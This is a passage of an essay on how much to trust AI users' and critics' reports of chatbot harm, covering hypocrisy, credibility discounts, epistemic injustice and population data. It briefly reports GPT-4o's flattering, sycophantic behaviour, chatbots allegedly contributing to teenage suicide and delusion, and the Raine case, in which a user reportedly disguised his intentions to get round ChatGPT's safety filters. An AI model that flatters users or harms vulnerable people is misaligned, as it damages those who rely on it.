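3. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.
4. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for the fault he shares.

Step 3 is open to doubt. A man who campaigns against free speech rejects the basis of his own right to speak, but most people would not say that he has lost that right. Other philosophers deny that the hypocrite loses his standing because he rejects equality, and *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the account against three such challenges.

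*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* argues that when people challenge a blamer's standing, their points are really about the supposed wrongdoing. Suppose a novelist condemns a colleague for planning a book with ChatGPT, and the colleague answers that the novelist uses it to write publicity. They would learn more by asking whether the two uses differ and whether either is wrong than by arguing about who may blame whom.

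Even if Fritz and Miller are right, Kate is still guilty of cheating. They also treat standing as only one consideration among several, so blame from a person who lacks it may sometimes be appropriate.

### A report of harm is not a demand to abstain

Fritz and Miller define blame as a belief that someone acted wrongly, or that something about them is morally bad, together with an attitude such as resentment, indignation or guilt. A person can say "This tool harmed my concentration" without having either the belief or the attitude. Someone who says that a new mattress hurts their back is not accusing anyone, and their own past conduct doesn't affect whether they can say it. The debate about standing therefore doesn't apply to the central claim in Wilson's post.

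Wilson criticises AI companies for designing their products to increase use. He would be a hypocrite about that if he designed products the same way and excused himself, but paying for a subscription is a different act. If he feels guilty about his lost evenings, he is blaming himself, which a hypocrite fails to do.

The charge is stronger against someone who tells others not to use AI. She may be giving friendly advice, like the father's, and advice need not involve blame. But a critic who says that using AI is wrong, resents others for using it, and uses it herself without a second thought is in Jeff's position. Her colleagues can fairly object to being lectured by her, but they still need to answer her reasons for thinking it wrong.

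Whether a critic's use of AI is inconsistent depends on what the critic asks of people. In early 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow, a well-known opponent of the big technology companies, criticised people who refuse AI altogether. Hähnel (2026), in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*, quotes him calling "purity culture" a trap that reduces "all politics to personal consumption choices". The blogger tante answered in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world* that people who refuse AI want their actions to match their values and don't expect their refusal to get rid of OpenAI. brennan.day's *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* expressed surprise that a critic like Doctorow would defend generative AI.

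The people tante describes refuse to use AI solely to match their actions to their values, so any of them who secretly used ChatGPT would be seriously inconsistent. But *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, a review of Doctorow's book on AI, quotes him telling readers to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". Someone who accepts that advice can use AI every day without contradicting it.

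*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* considers the option of refusing AI and telling others to refuse, but concludes that this would be "righteous but ineffective", because people are no more likely to give up AI than smoking. This objection is about whether such a campaign would work, so it applies equally to campaigners who have never used a chatbot.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites because condemning an act falsely signals that the speaker doesn't commit it. The researchers tested this in five studies, which are described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

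In the first study, 619 people read about an athlete taking banned drugs, a student cheating in a take-home exam, an employee missing a deadline on a team project and a member of a hiking club being unfaithful. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they had no information about the character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning the behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do this". In the third study, which concerned illegal music downloads, participants thought less of a downloader who condemned downloading than of one who lied about doing it.

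The fourth study is the most relevant to people who criticise a tool they use. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, the characters admitted to a different but equally serious fault, and participants did not judge them any less harshly for it. Confession seems to work by correcting the false signal, which a confession about something else doesn't do.

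If this explanation is right, Wilson has given listeners little reason to resent him, because he sends no false signal about his use of AI, unlike a critic who condemns AI-written prose while hiding that she publishes it. The Philosophical Salon essay similarly ends by advising critics to use AI in their criticism and stop hiding it.

But admitting inconsistency may not always protect a speaker. In six studies with 3,545 participants, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* found that people penalise speakers who say it is sometimes acceptable to lie, even when this honestly describes the speakers' own behaviour. It argues that this penalty can be greater than the penalty for hypocrisy. The two results may be compatible, because Jordan's honest hypocrites endorsed a strict rule and confessed to breaking it, whereas the speakers in these studies relaxed the rule. "AI ruins my concentration and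 I still use it" is closer to a confession, while "Some uses of AI are fine and others aren't" may get a cooler reception, even if it is more accurate.

These studies were about acts that most people already consider wrong, such as cheating and infidelity. Many people see nothing wrong with using a chatbot, so a critic's use of one may bother them less. The participants also judged fictional characters, and finding a character likeable differs from believing what the character said.

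### A climate scientist with a large energy bill

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) looked more directly at whether listeners accept advice. In May 2017, 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher, who told the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. He also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone asked about his own home, he described either a modest house with efficient appliances or a large one with a high energy bill. Each participant read one version, assigned at random.

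Attari and colleagues combined participants' ratings on six statements about the researcher's credibility into a score from −1 to +1. The average was 0.51 for the researcher with the modest house and 0.07 for the one with the large house. In an earlier study by the same team, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00.

Part of this drop comes from participants reading the story correctly. Two of the six statements were that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice and that he had good reasons for his behaviour. If the average answer to these two fell from "agree" to "disagree" and no other answer changed, the score would drop by 0.33, three-quarters of the observed 0.44. A participant could disagree with both statements and still trust everything the researcher said about the climate.

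Support for his policies fell much less. On a scale from 1 to 5, it was about 0.2 points lower for most policies when he had the large house. For renewable energy the difference was 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. As a share of each scale's full range, his credibility fell by 22% and policy support by about 5%. This is roughly how someone who understood the *tu quoque* fallacy might respond.

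Credibility was associated with a larger difference in what participants said they would do themselves. Attari and colleagues estimate that 32% of those who gave the researcher the lowest credibility score intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who gave him the highest. But credibility was not randomly assigned, so some of this gap may reflect pre-existing differences between participants. These were also stated intentions, and Attari and colleagues did not check what participants did later.

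A second survey, of 1,772 people, suggested that speakers can recover. Researchers who had once flown often or wasted energy at home scored about as well as those with a low footprint if they had since cut back, even partially.

Listeners also seem to see hypocrisy where they have no evidence of inconsistency. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, an activist and one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. They rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, though no less persuasive. In the version about recycling, the activist's profile mentioned rallies and letters to politicians but not whether the scientist recycled.

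*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* (2023) proposes that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy to dismiss a message that threatens them, for example by trying to control them or making them look bad by comparison. That may be true of some people who call AI critics hypocrites. But a critic who rejected the charge because of the accuser's motives would also be judging a claim by the person who made it.

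The climate results may not carry over to AI. The researcher was giving advice, while a user like Wilson is mainly describing what happened to him. Wilson also learned what he knows about Claude by using it for months, whereas the researcher didn't learn about the climate by running up a large energy bill. Listeners might therefore find a critic more credible for having used the tool, though none of these experiments tested that.

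### The double bind of users and abstainers

Critics who give up AI avoid the charge of hypocrisy but are then accused of not knowing what they are talking about. In January 2026 a self-described "staunch" critic of language models published *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, a list of rules for people who want a debate. One rule is not to tell the critic to "just" use a better model, a newer version or a cleverer prompt. The critic had used AI for work and had a terrible experience. The Philosophical Salon essay makes a milder version of the objection. It says the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* argues that AI does not work, would be more convincing if they had engaged with artists who use it.

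Environmental advocates have a similar problem. In Sparkman and Attari (2020), *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, 2,362 Americans read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist or a neighbour, who recommended a renewable electricity plan. Her household was in the bottom 5%, the top 50% or the top 1% for energy efficiency, with diet and travel habits to match. She was less credible and less persuasive when she was wasteful, especially as a scientist. But when she was exemplary, eating no meat or cheese and never flying, she did no better than when she was moderate, and perhaps slightly worse. The researchers had expected this because people can feel judged by someone who behaves much better than they do.

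The moderate Branner shows that an advocate can avoid both penalties. A critic of AI may find that harder if one listener objects to any use and another to any abstention. Either objection could be reasonable, but a single listener cannot consistently count both use and abstention against the same claim. If learning that a critic uses AI makes her claim less likely to be true, learning that she abstains must make it more likely, as with users' praise and complaints.

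Which objection is stronger depends on what the critic claims.

| Claim | "You don't use it" | "You use it yourself" |
|---|---|---|
| It harmed my concentration | Decisive if the speaker never used it | Almost irrelevant |
| I find it hard to stop | Decisive if the speaker never used it | Slightly supports the claim |
| It is useless for my work | Strong | Strong if the use is frequent and voluntary |
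| Its makers took books without permission | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Nobody should use it | Weak | Bears on sincerity and standing |

Only people who have used a tool can testify that it harmed them, so a listener who dismisses current users as hypocrites can accept that testimony only from people who have stopped. But someone can support a general claim that AI harms learning without first-hand experience. Researchers who had never used a chatbot could have run the trial in the Turkish high school and found the same fall in exam scores.

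*How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* asks enthusiasts who offer anecdotes to explain how they allow for the biases that AI use tends to produce, and to measure what they can. This request is more useful than either objection. Critics should do the same with their own anecdotes, including the author's terrible experience.

People who used AI heavily and then gave it up can best answer both objections, since they have experience and their conduct matches their advice. But their experience soon goes out of date. "Try the new model" is a reasonable reply to someone who left because of mistakes that newer models no longer make. It is a poor reply to Wilson, because he was distracted by how easily he could turn a passing idea into a working program, and a better model might make that problem worse.

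## How listeners discount what current users say

The charge of hypocrisy is based on what critics do. Listeners also set users' reports aside because they assume the users handle the tool badly, depend on it, are ill or gullible, or have something to gain. Each assumption leads to a credibility discount, which means the listener believes the speaker less because of who the speaker is or what the speaker does.

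It is sometimes fair to discount a report because of a trait the user is thought to have. To check, a listener can ask whether that trait would make the user likely to give this report even if it were false. A listener who doesn't ask this, or who has no evidence that the user has the trait, is relying on a label instead of finding out what happened.

### "You used it wrong"

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had started using for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that it had distributed "a defective product" and failed to warn parents of known dangers, according to TechSpot. In a November filing, which PC Gamer quotes from a Guardian report, OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT for causing or contributing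 to the harm "in whole or in part". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get round its safety filters. It also said that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

This is a legal argument about liability, but it also includes factual claims, and part of it is fair. If someone deliberately gets around a safeguard, what happens next is weaker evidence of how the product treats people who don't. The chat log can show whether Raine did this. But "in part" doesn't rule out that ChatGPT also contributed, and it could have given some terrible replies as well as 100 good ones.

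The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI had not addressed the suit's claims about the product, Asianet Newsable reports, including the claim that it had rushed GPT-4o to market. Nothing Raine did can settle that. It depends on how OpenAI tested the model and what it knew before the release. (The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew can't settle it either, because it came out about two weeks after his death.)

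OpenAI also relied on Raine's own account. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes the company as saying he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. A user may well lie to get past a filter and still tell the truth about his life, but anyone who believes one part of a log and doubts another needs a reason.

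How common the misuse is also matters. In the Turkish trial, asking GPT Base for answers was a bad way to learn maths, yet it was the pupils' most common request. When a harm comes from the way most people use a tool, telling one user that they used it wrong does not explain why so many others did the same.

"You used it wrong" is a good reply when using the tool differently would have prevented the problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied users were largely to blame for Claude Code's decline. Raising the effort setting would have helped some users, but it would not have fixed the bug that Anthropic later found.

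### "You depend on it"

Listeners also discounted the people who praised GPT-4o and campaigned to keep it. OpenAI's public concern about emotional reliance encouraged listeners to see the protest as a symptom of that reliance. On 6 November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote on X that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Wu records the post and notes that it was later deleted.

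Taken literally, roon's remark is about the model, not about whether its users are reliable. "Insufficiently aligned" means that the model doesn't behave well enough, which is a serious objection to a model with a history of flattery. But a badly aligned model can still help someone write, so the objection doesn't show that users were wrong when they said they had lost a useful tool.

A "dependent" user may also be someone who relies on a tool for practical tasks without being attached to it. In Lai's sample, 192 posts described relying on GPT-4o for practical tasks, and 99 of these expressed no attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Depending on a tool in this way, as a baker depends on an oven, doesn't necessarily make someone a bad judge of it. All 1,482 posts in the sample came from only 381 accounts,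 though, so they don't show how common such users are.

Dependence in the stronger sense is a fair reason to doubt a user's praise. Someone who dreads losing a chatbot has a motive to play down its faults, and may sincerely overestimate how badly they would cope without it. But that dread gives them no motive to invent a harm, and when they say the tool is hurting them, the dependence may be part of the harm they are reporting.

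Observers may also assume that people depend on AI merely because they use it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people tended to see colleagues who worked with AI as dependent on it, and helped them less.

### "You are ill, or easily fooled"

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which many people consider the first chatbot, and was disturbed by how readily its users credited it with understanding. In 1976 he called this "powerful delusional thinking". Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, explains that a listener cannot make that diagnosis from a user's words alone, because someone who says a chatbot is conscious might be expressing any of ten attitudes. A company may say it to attract customers, a survey respondent because it seems expected, and a user of a companion app because pretending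 is more fun. Others believe it, and a few are deluded.

Peters also cites recent surveys in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. Most experts see little or no evidence for this, and Peters thinks many people who say it deserve blame for ignoring the evidence. But an opinion this common is a poor way to identify people who are ill.

Illness is sometimes a good reason for doubt, because people in a psychotic episode often lose insight into their own condition. Even then, a listener can check particular claims. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, retell the case of a young man on a psychiatric ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the time. The staff took this for a delusion, but it was true. Their doubt may have been reasonable, since few people are related to a head of state, but they still had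 reason to check. When the claim is about what a chatbot wrote, the chat log makes checking easier.

People also apply the label "AI psychosis" to satisfied users. During the dispute over Claude Code, Muratcan Koylan, who works at the AI company Sully.ai, complained on X that the Claude Code team and "people deep in AI psychosis" had been "gaslighting anyone who raises concerns". Koylan was right that the tool had problems, but those who disagreed may not have run into them. Listeners can't learn anything from users if they attribute complaints to incompetence and praise to psychosis.

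### "You have something to gain"

Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said in the same dispute that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan, who takes the figure from Forbes, says that the team tracked defects, security issues and how often Claude completed its tasks. TrustedSec and Veracode, whose tests found almost no difference between Claude models, may both gain business when people worry about insecure code. That gives listeners some reason to be careful with both companies' results, but it can't explain why the results are so different. To explain that, a listener would have to compare what the companies tested and how.

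A speaker's interest weakens a report to the extent that they would have made it even if it were false. Suppose a tool's competitors would publicly criticise it 80% of the time if it harmed people and 60% of the time if it didn't. Their criticism would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If the corresponding figures for the tool's admirers were 20% and 2%, their criticism would have a ratio of 10. A listener should therefore give more weight to criticism from an admirer, even though admirers criticise the tool less often.

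In a lawsuit such as the Raines', both sides have a stake in the outcome, so pointing out one side's stake is no reason to favour the other's account. The chat log is valuable evidence partly because nobody wrote it with a trial in mind.

### When a discount is an injustice

A listener can be wrong to discount a report without treating the speaker unjustly. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credibility. She holds that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) accordingly accept that a known liar lacks credibility for a good reason.

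Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in Alabama in 1935 convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of raping a white girl, even though his lawyer has shown that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. On Fricker's reading, prejudice affects the jurors' judgment so deeply that they really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking he is innocent and convicting him anyway.

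Fricker contrasts this with a philosopher who meets an academic and looks him up online. His name appears under medical sciences, so the philosopher assumes he is a doctor and gives little weight to his views on a technical question in ethics. He is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. The philosopher has underrated him through an innocent mistake. Fricker says that even a hopelessly careless web search would not have made this a testimonial injustice, because the error involved no prejudice.

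In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, Kidd and Carel (2016) apply the idea to people with chronic physical illnesses. They argue that doctors and others too often stereotype ill people as confused, overemotional or prone to moaning. They cite a 1984 study in which doctors let patients finish their opening statement in only 17 of 74 visits, and interrupted after an average of 18 seconds. Kidd and Carel accept that conditions such as dementia and psychosis can make a person less reliable. They also accept that patients often understand parts of their illness less well than their doctors do, but deny that this makes them worse witnesses in general. Wilson, likewise, may not fully understand the AI tool and still be a reliable witness to his lost evenings.

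Nielsen and colleagues doubt that the idea transfers so easily. They found no study that measured how common testimonial injustice is in healthcare, and they argue that many of the published examples do not show that the doctor was prejudiced. In one, a woman being stitched after giving birth says that it really hurts, and the doctor tells her that she doesn't need anaesthetic because he is nearly finished. He may have dismissed her pain, or he may have judged that the injections would hurt more than one last stitch. Only evidence about his reasons could show which. A doctor who interrupts after 18 seconds may also be either prejudiced or short of time.

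AI users are at best a marginal case of the injustice Fricker describes. She is mainly concerned with prejudices about race, gender, class and similar identities, which follow people through work, education, politics and the courts. Most people choose to use a chatbot and can usually keep quiet about it. That choice does not rule them out completely, because Fricker also recognises incidental injustices, which are confined to one setting. Nielsen and colleagues give her example of scientists at a conference who dismiss a speaker for being a philosopher of science, also a chosen occupation. A listener who assumes that all AI users are lazy or deluded, and won't change their mind when shown otherwise, could do a user this smaller kind of injustice.

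According to Nielsen and colleagues, the prejudice in Fricker's account has to be unintentional, which is another reason most of the episodes above fail the test. OpenAI's lawyers presumably chose the misuse defence on purpose, so it is not testimonial injustice even if it is unfair. Anthropic's first response to complaints about Claude Code may have been only a factual mistake. A stronger candidate would be a case in which someone with a history of mental illness says that a chatbot harmed them and listeners consider only the diagnosis. The prejudice would be about mental illness, and the person would have faced it long before they used a chatbot.

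*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) also applies Fricker's idea to AI, but it is concerned with prejudice that AI systems spread, not with disbelief of their users. Its opening example is more relevant here because it involves people whose complaints were dismissed. After Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a polluted river, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until researchers found alarming levels of lead. The residents could see and smell that something was wrong, but it took a test to find the lead. Officials did not need to decide whether their disbelief was unjust before testing the water.

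### What people think of colleagues who use AI

Experiments confirm that people think less of AI users in some settings. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four, with 4,439 participants in total, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) gives the details. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated those with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent. In another, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between job candidates, knowing that their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose someone who used it daily.

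The penalty disappeared when the task was clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty therefore depended on the task and on who was judging, which is a further reason to doubt that AI users face prejudice in every setting.

Reviewers in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) assessed identical code, and those who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, which suggests that it may build on existing prejudices, though Reif and colleagues found no such differences by age or gender. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book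 appointments with them.

None of these experiments measured whether participants believed anything an AI user said. Someone can think a colleague is lazy and still believe her when she says a chatbot kept her up until 3 a.m. If they doubt her competence, they might reasonably be less inclined to trust her explanation of a software fault, but she doesn't need technical skill to notice that she is tired.

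The judgments also depend on what people use AI for. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people were much less critical of using AI to write code or organise a schedule than of using it for social tasks. If this carries over to testimony, listeners may discount a person who reports harm from a companion chatbot more than they discount a programmer like Wilson.

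### Critics from inside, and against their own interest

Older research suggests that listeners might believe a current user's criticism more readily than an outsider's. Matthew Hornsey, a psychologist, found that people take criticism of their group better when it comes from a member. In a 2004 news release from the University of Queensland, he summed up their attitude as "It's ok if we say it, but they can't". He found this attitude among Australians, Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, and attributed it to suspicion of outsiders' motives. In experiments, Australian participants were more defensive when foreigners criticised Australia than when Australians did, however much experience of the country the foreigners had.

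If the same is true of AI, other users may give Wilson more credit for his obvious fondness for Claude than for his months of using it. But *Rules of engagement*, which reports three experiments on public debate about refugees, found that people saw internal critics as both more expert and more constructive. So experience may matter when listeners infer it from a critic's membership in the group.

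Later work has supported the effect and found a limit to it. *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* points out that most of the classic experiments were too small and relied on answers that had no consequences for participants. Its own larger experiment, which also measured behaviour, found the effect again, and it was even stronger among bystanders who belonged to neither group. But *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* found that insider critics lose their advantage when the group feels under threat, because people begin to suspect their motives too. AI enthusiasts who feel under attack might therefore treat a critical user as a traitor. It is also unclear whether users of the same chatbot feel like a group in the way Australians do.

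The other line of research concerns speakers who argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people read an argument by either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power the courts should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which would be bad for him. A developer who earns her living with a coding agent and says it is damaging her skills is in a similar position. Wilson's case is weaker, because he loses little by criticising Claude and a vivid post may win him readers.

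| Study | What it measured | Belief in a speaker's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Reif and colleagues | Perceived laziness, diligence and competence; hiring choices | No |
| Acar and colleagues | Perceived competence | No |
| *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* | Perceived warmth and competence; willingness to book | No |
| Hornsey's experiments on Australians | Defensiveness; whether criticism seemed constructive | Not directly |
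| *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* | Openness to criticism | Not directly |
| Walster, Aronson and Abrahams | Agreement with an argument | The closest, but about policy |

The 1966 experiment comes closest to measuring belief, but its participants judged an opinion about the courts rather than a report of the speaker's own experience. None of the studies cited here tested whether people believe someone who says AI has harmed them, so it is unknown whether current users of AI lose or gain credibility overall.

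Researchers could test this by showing people the same post and varying only whether its author still uses the tool, has given it up, or earns a living from it. They should ask separately whether readers believe the author lost the evenings and whether they blame the tool.

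## Weighing individual reports against figures for whole populations

A listener can believe every word of David Wilson's post and still reply that most users are fine. That reply usually sounds more scientific than calling him a hypocrite because it comes with a number. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

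Average use can be low even when some people use a tool heavily. Suppose 2% of teenagers spend three hours on ChatGPT on a given day and the other 98% average about 11.6 minutes. The overall average is then only 15 minutes. Among ten million teenagers, that 2% would be 200,000 people, and a parent worried about one of them could be right.

Aggregate data, which describe many users together, can show how common a problem is and whether people with a tool do worse than similar people without it, which no single user can tell. They can also reveal losses too small for anyone to notice. But researchers have to decide beforehand what to count. A user's report can describe a harm that nobody thought of counting, or one so rare that a sample is unlikely to include it.

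When a figure and a report seem to conflict, it helps to ask whether the figure would have been different if the report were true. OpenAI's average would have been almost the same whether or not ChatGPT had harmed a few thousand teenagers, so the average is almost no evidence against their parents' reports.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest published count of users in distress comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many people using ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of three kinds of trouble. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put weekly users at more than 800 million at the time.

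| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The same estimates sound reassuring as percentages and alarming as numbers of people.

OpenAI detects these signs automatically and accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave an updated count of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates.

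A weekly rate is easy to misread as a yearly one. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.07%. If they were different users each week, it would be about 3.6%. OpenAI could work out which is closer by following accounts over time, but nobody outside the company can.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. People who are already ill use it too, and someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans may be looking for help. A weekly count cannot distinguish the users Morrin describes, who drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, from people who have been ill for years.

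### A four-week trial of 981 people

A randomised trial is better suited to questions about cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

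People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The differences were small. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.03 points higher on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 points higher on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. Participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made some of them lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more.

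The researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic. After adjusting for time spent, they found that participants who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes might have come from the holidays or the time of year, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The trial therefore compares ways of using ChatGPT and cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

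Many people also dropped out or did not meet the study's requirements. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 981 completed it. The study excluded data from people who missed three days in a row, so a participant who became distressed and stopped talking to the chatbot would probably not appear in the results.

### 38 patients in Danish psychiatric records

Psychiatric records cover people whom a trial of healthy volunteers is likely to miss. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of them. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and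 five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of all those in the search. OpenAI's rate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but the two figures aren't comparable. OpenAI counted signs of illness among all kinds of users in one week, while the Danish team counted apparent harm among psychiatric patients over nearly three years.

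The 0.07% figure is also not a good estimate of the share of Danish patients harmed by chatbots. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they will have missed some cases. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. Dividing the 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots gives 30%, but the rate among all patients who use chatbots is probably lower, because staff had more reason to write about a chatbot when it seemed to be causing trouble.

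The Danish researchers stressed that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without chatbots. Others who described the study dropped this caution. Reiter wrote in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that chatbot use "caused harm" in the 38 cases. The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use had "directly led" to worsening illness and suicides. A reader who came across all three accounts might think that three separate sources agreed, though all three rely on the same set of notes.

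### What surveys can add

A representative survey can reach people who would never post about a chatbot or see a psychiatrist. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people said they used chatbots for their mental health. Some sampled the general population in Germany and Britain, and others chatbot users in the United States. The surveys measured use, and the chatbots may have helped many of the people who reported using them.

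The same method would work well for a common harm. Suppose 15% of 2,000 randomly chosen users say that a chatbot regularly distracts them from planned work. The margin of sampling error would be less than two percentage points. The survey would estimate how many people share Wilson's complaint, but it couldn't determine how often the chatbot is the cause.

Surveys are much worse at measuring rare harms than common ones. OpenAI flagged possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be one or two people in a survey of 2,000. If 1% of respondents ticked the wrong box, they would add about 20 false reports. People in the middle of a psychotic episode are also unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

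People sometimes contrast "anecdotes" with "data", but much of the data about harm consists of self-reports that researchers have collected systematically.

| Evidence | Use of self-reports | Who holds the original records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly estimates | Automated detection relies on what users write | OpenAI |
| The trial of 981 people | All four main outcomes; time spent came from message records | The researchers at MIT and OpenAI |
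| Danish psychiatric records | Staff combined patients' accounts with their own observations | The regional health service |
| Surveys of chatbot use | All answers | The survey researchers |

AI companies hold the most useful records, including complete conversations, the model that produced each reply and the total number of users. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* lists several things outsiders do not know about OpenAI's alerts to parents, such as how often the system fails to send one and how long they take to arrive. Some governments are trying to force disclosure. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported in June 2026 that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety.

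### What a trial with no cases would rule out

Suppose none of the 981 people in the trial had developed some serious harm, such as a delusion. The trial did not test for delusions, but the calculation shows the most that a study of this size could have found. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes no cases is:

chance of no cases = (1 − p)^n

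When a study of *n* people finds no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is the rate at which such a study would have a 5% chance of finding none. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, so for 981 people it is 3/981, or about 0.3%. Among 900 million users, that rate would mean about 2.75 million cases, so a study of this size could find none even if millions of people worldwide were affected.

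The 2.75 million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. It would be as wrong for a critic to say the trial found up to 2.75 million victims as for a company to say it found none.

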